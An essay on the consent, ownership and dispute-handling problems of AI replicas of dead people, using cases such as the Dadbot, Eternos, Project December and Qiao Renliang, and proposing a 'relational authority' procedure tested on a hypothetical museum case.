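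James Vlahos interviewed his father, John, for an oral history after John received a terminal diagnosis. He turned about a dozen hour-long interviews, roughly 200 pages of transcript, into the Dadbot, a program that matched a user's words to prepared replies, including his father's stories, jokes, songs and edited recordings. John took part while alive, and much of what the Dadbot says can be traced to him. But no public document sets out who may inherit it, who may delete it or what happens if another relative objects. John's cooperation also wouldn't obviously cover feeding the interviews to a language model, which would produce sentences he had never supplied.

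Michael Bommer, a 61-year-old with terminal colon cancer who lived near Berlin, commissioned his own replica after his wife, Anett, said she would miss being able to ask him questions. With Eternos, a company run by his friend Robert LoCascio, he recorded 300 phrases for a copy of his voice and answered questions about his life. His agreement was at least as clear as John Vlahos's, but it had to cover answers he would never hear, which the replica generates using Eternos's own model and others from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral.

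Bommer demonstrated his replica by asking it about his first date with Anett. It replied that they had met online and that he'd had a feeling she would suit him. Bommer could judge whether that was true, but after his death only Anett could. She wasn't sure she would use the replica, and pictured herself on the sofa with one of his old sweaters instead.

LoCascio told reporters that the rights in such a replica belong to the person and can pass to relatives. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, also thinks a replica that someone commissions before death would probably be inheritable property, but that relatives might only lease one that a company built from online material. Owning a replica may be of little use if it runs only on the company's systems. LoCascio has since turned Eternos into Uare.ai, which announced in *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial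 Intelligence* that it was expanding from legacies into everyday life. Bommer wanted something his wife could keep in a drawer and take out if she needed it. Public sources don't show whether the company's change affected his replica.

Joshua Barbeau gave Project December, a text-chat service, old messages from his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and a short description of her. A language model then wrote new messages in her style. There is no record that Pereira agreed to this or that her family objected. Barbeau was well placed to judge whether the messages sounded like her, but knowing how she wrote did not give him her permission to write as her. The conversations were private at the time, which limited the audience, but the public record shows no way for anyone else who loved her to correct the replica. Customers now need even less material than Barbeau had. CBS News describes a questionnaire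 about the person's traits and a $10 fee.

In March 2024, videos of a synthetic Qiao Renliang greeting fans appeared on Chinese short-video platforms. The singer had not given permission, and the videos did not come from anyone close to him. His father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the video to be removed. Chinese reporters linked such clips to a wider trade that included paid courses in making them. Later reports said the content had been taken down, but the public record doesn't establish that every platform removed it or blocked new copies. Qiao's father had to deal with platforms, strangers and anyone who had saved the file, whereas a relative who disliked the Dadbot could raise it with James Vlahos.

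### Relational authority

To deal with such cases, Shi and DiFranzo propose *relational authority*, the idea that several parties have claims over who may create, change, share or end a replica. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* had already distinguished the data donor from the recipient and the user. Shi and DiFranzo add the provider, the public and people who share the records. In their account, the parties' claims change when the replica begins to generate speech, passes to someone new or reaches a larger audience.

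A service would keep a record of who made the replica, on what basis, and whether the person it depicts took part. It would distinguish recorded words from invented ones. People with a claim could receive notice, ask for a review and seek a correction. The service would explain what evidence it needs, whether it will pause the replica, who decides and how to appeal. It would also remove individual items on request, so that a sister could have her photograph taken out of a memorial and the rest left intact.

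The right to be heard extends beyond the estate to family, to anyone whose data, likeness or shared records are in the replica, and to people directly exposed to it. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (Khadka, Goswami and Das, 2026), a study of 800 Reddit posts about dead people's accounts and devices, offers some support for this breadth. The dead person's children were trying to act in 29 percent of the posts, and executors in only a small share. The posts were not about replicas, but they suggest that a complaints process open only to executors would turn away most of the people who come forward.

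Such a broad right cannot include a veto. A widower may talk to a replica every evening while his daughter wants it removed. If either could veto the other's choice, the daughter would always win, because one refusal would shut the replica down. And if anyone who encountered a replica could veto it, a Holocaust denier could have Eva Kor's testimony removed. An objector is instead entitled to have the service consider the claim, preserve the disputed material, state what authority it is relying on and explain its decision.

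The weakness of this idea is that it specifies who must be heard but not whose claim should prevail. A company could listen to the daughter, cite its contract with her father and change nothing. Relational authority therefore needs a rule that gives the dead person's own instructions priority, and a way to find those instructions. StoryFile argues that existing laws help only after someone has released an unauthorised replica, and that platforms cannot check for a "do not recreate me" instruction when they receive a file. StoryFile stands to gain from this argument because it is building an index of such permissions. But the Consumer Reports test supports the argument, because a ticked box would not have revealed a refusal.

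### Trying it on a museum

Hanna, the hypothetical survivor, told her museum, "Use it to teach people." Suppose the museum now wants to post her clip about her brother's death to ask for donations, along with a Spanish version in a clone of her voice. The clip includes a photograph of her brother that belongs to a cousin.

The museum would first have to write down its authority for each change. It has Hanna's remark about teaching, but nothing on fundraising or voice cloning. Staff would discover that gap before posting the appeal, when it is still easy to stop. They would then notify the cousin and perhaps Hanna's niece. If the niece accepts the appeal but dislikes the cloned voice, the museum can use subtitles. If the cousin wants the photograph out, an editor can remove it. Hanna's answer stays in the gallery in both cases. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the fundraising target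 should rule on these objections.

The procedure works less well if nobody objects. The niece's enthusiasm would not show that Hanna wanted her brother's death to raise money, and if the Nazis had murdered all her relatives, there might be no one to notify. The museum would then be reviewing its own proposal unopposed, so it could ask someone outside the institution, perhaps from a survivors' group, to argue against it. If the appeal goes ahead, the date of the recording and a note about any cloned voice should appear in the picture itself, because reposted clips will appear without the museum's web page.
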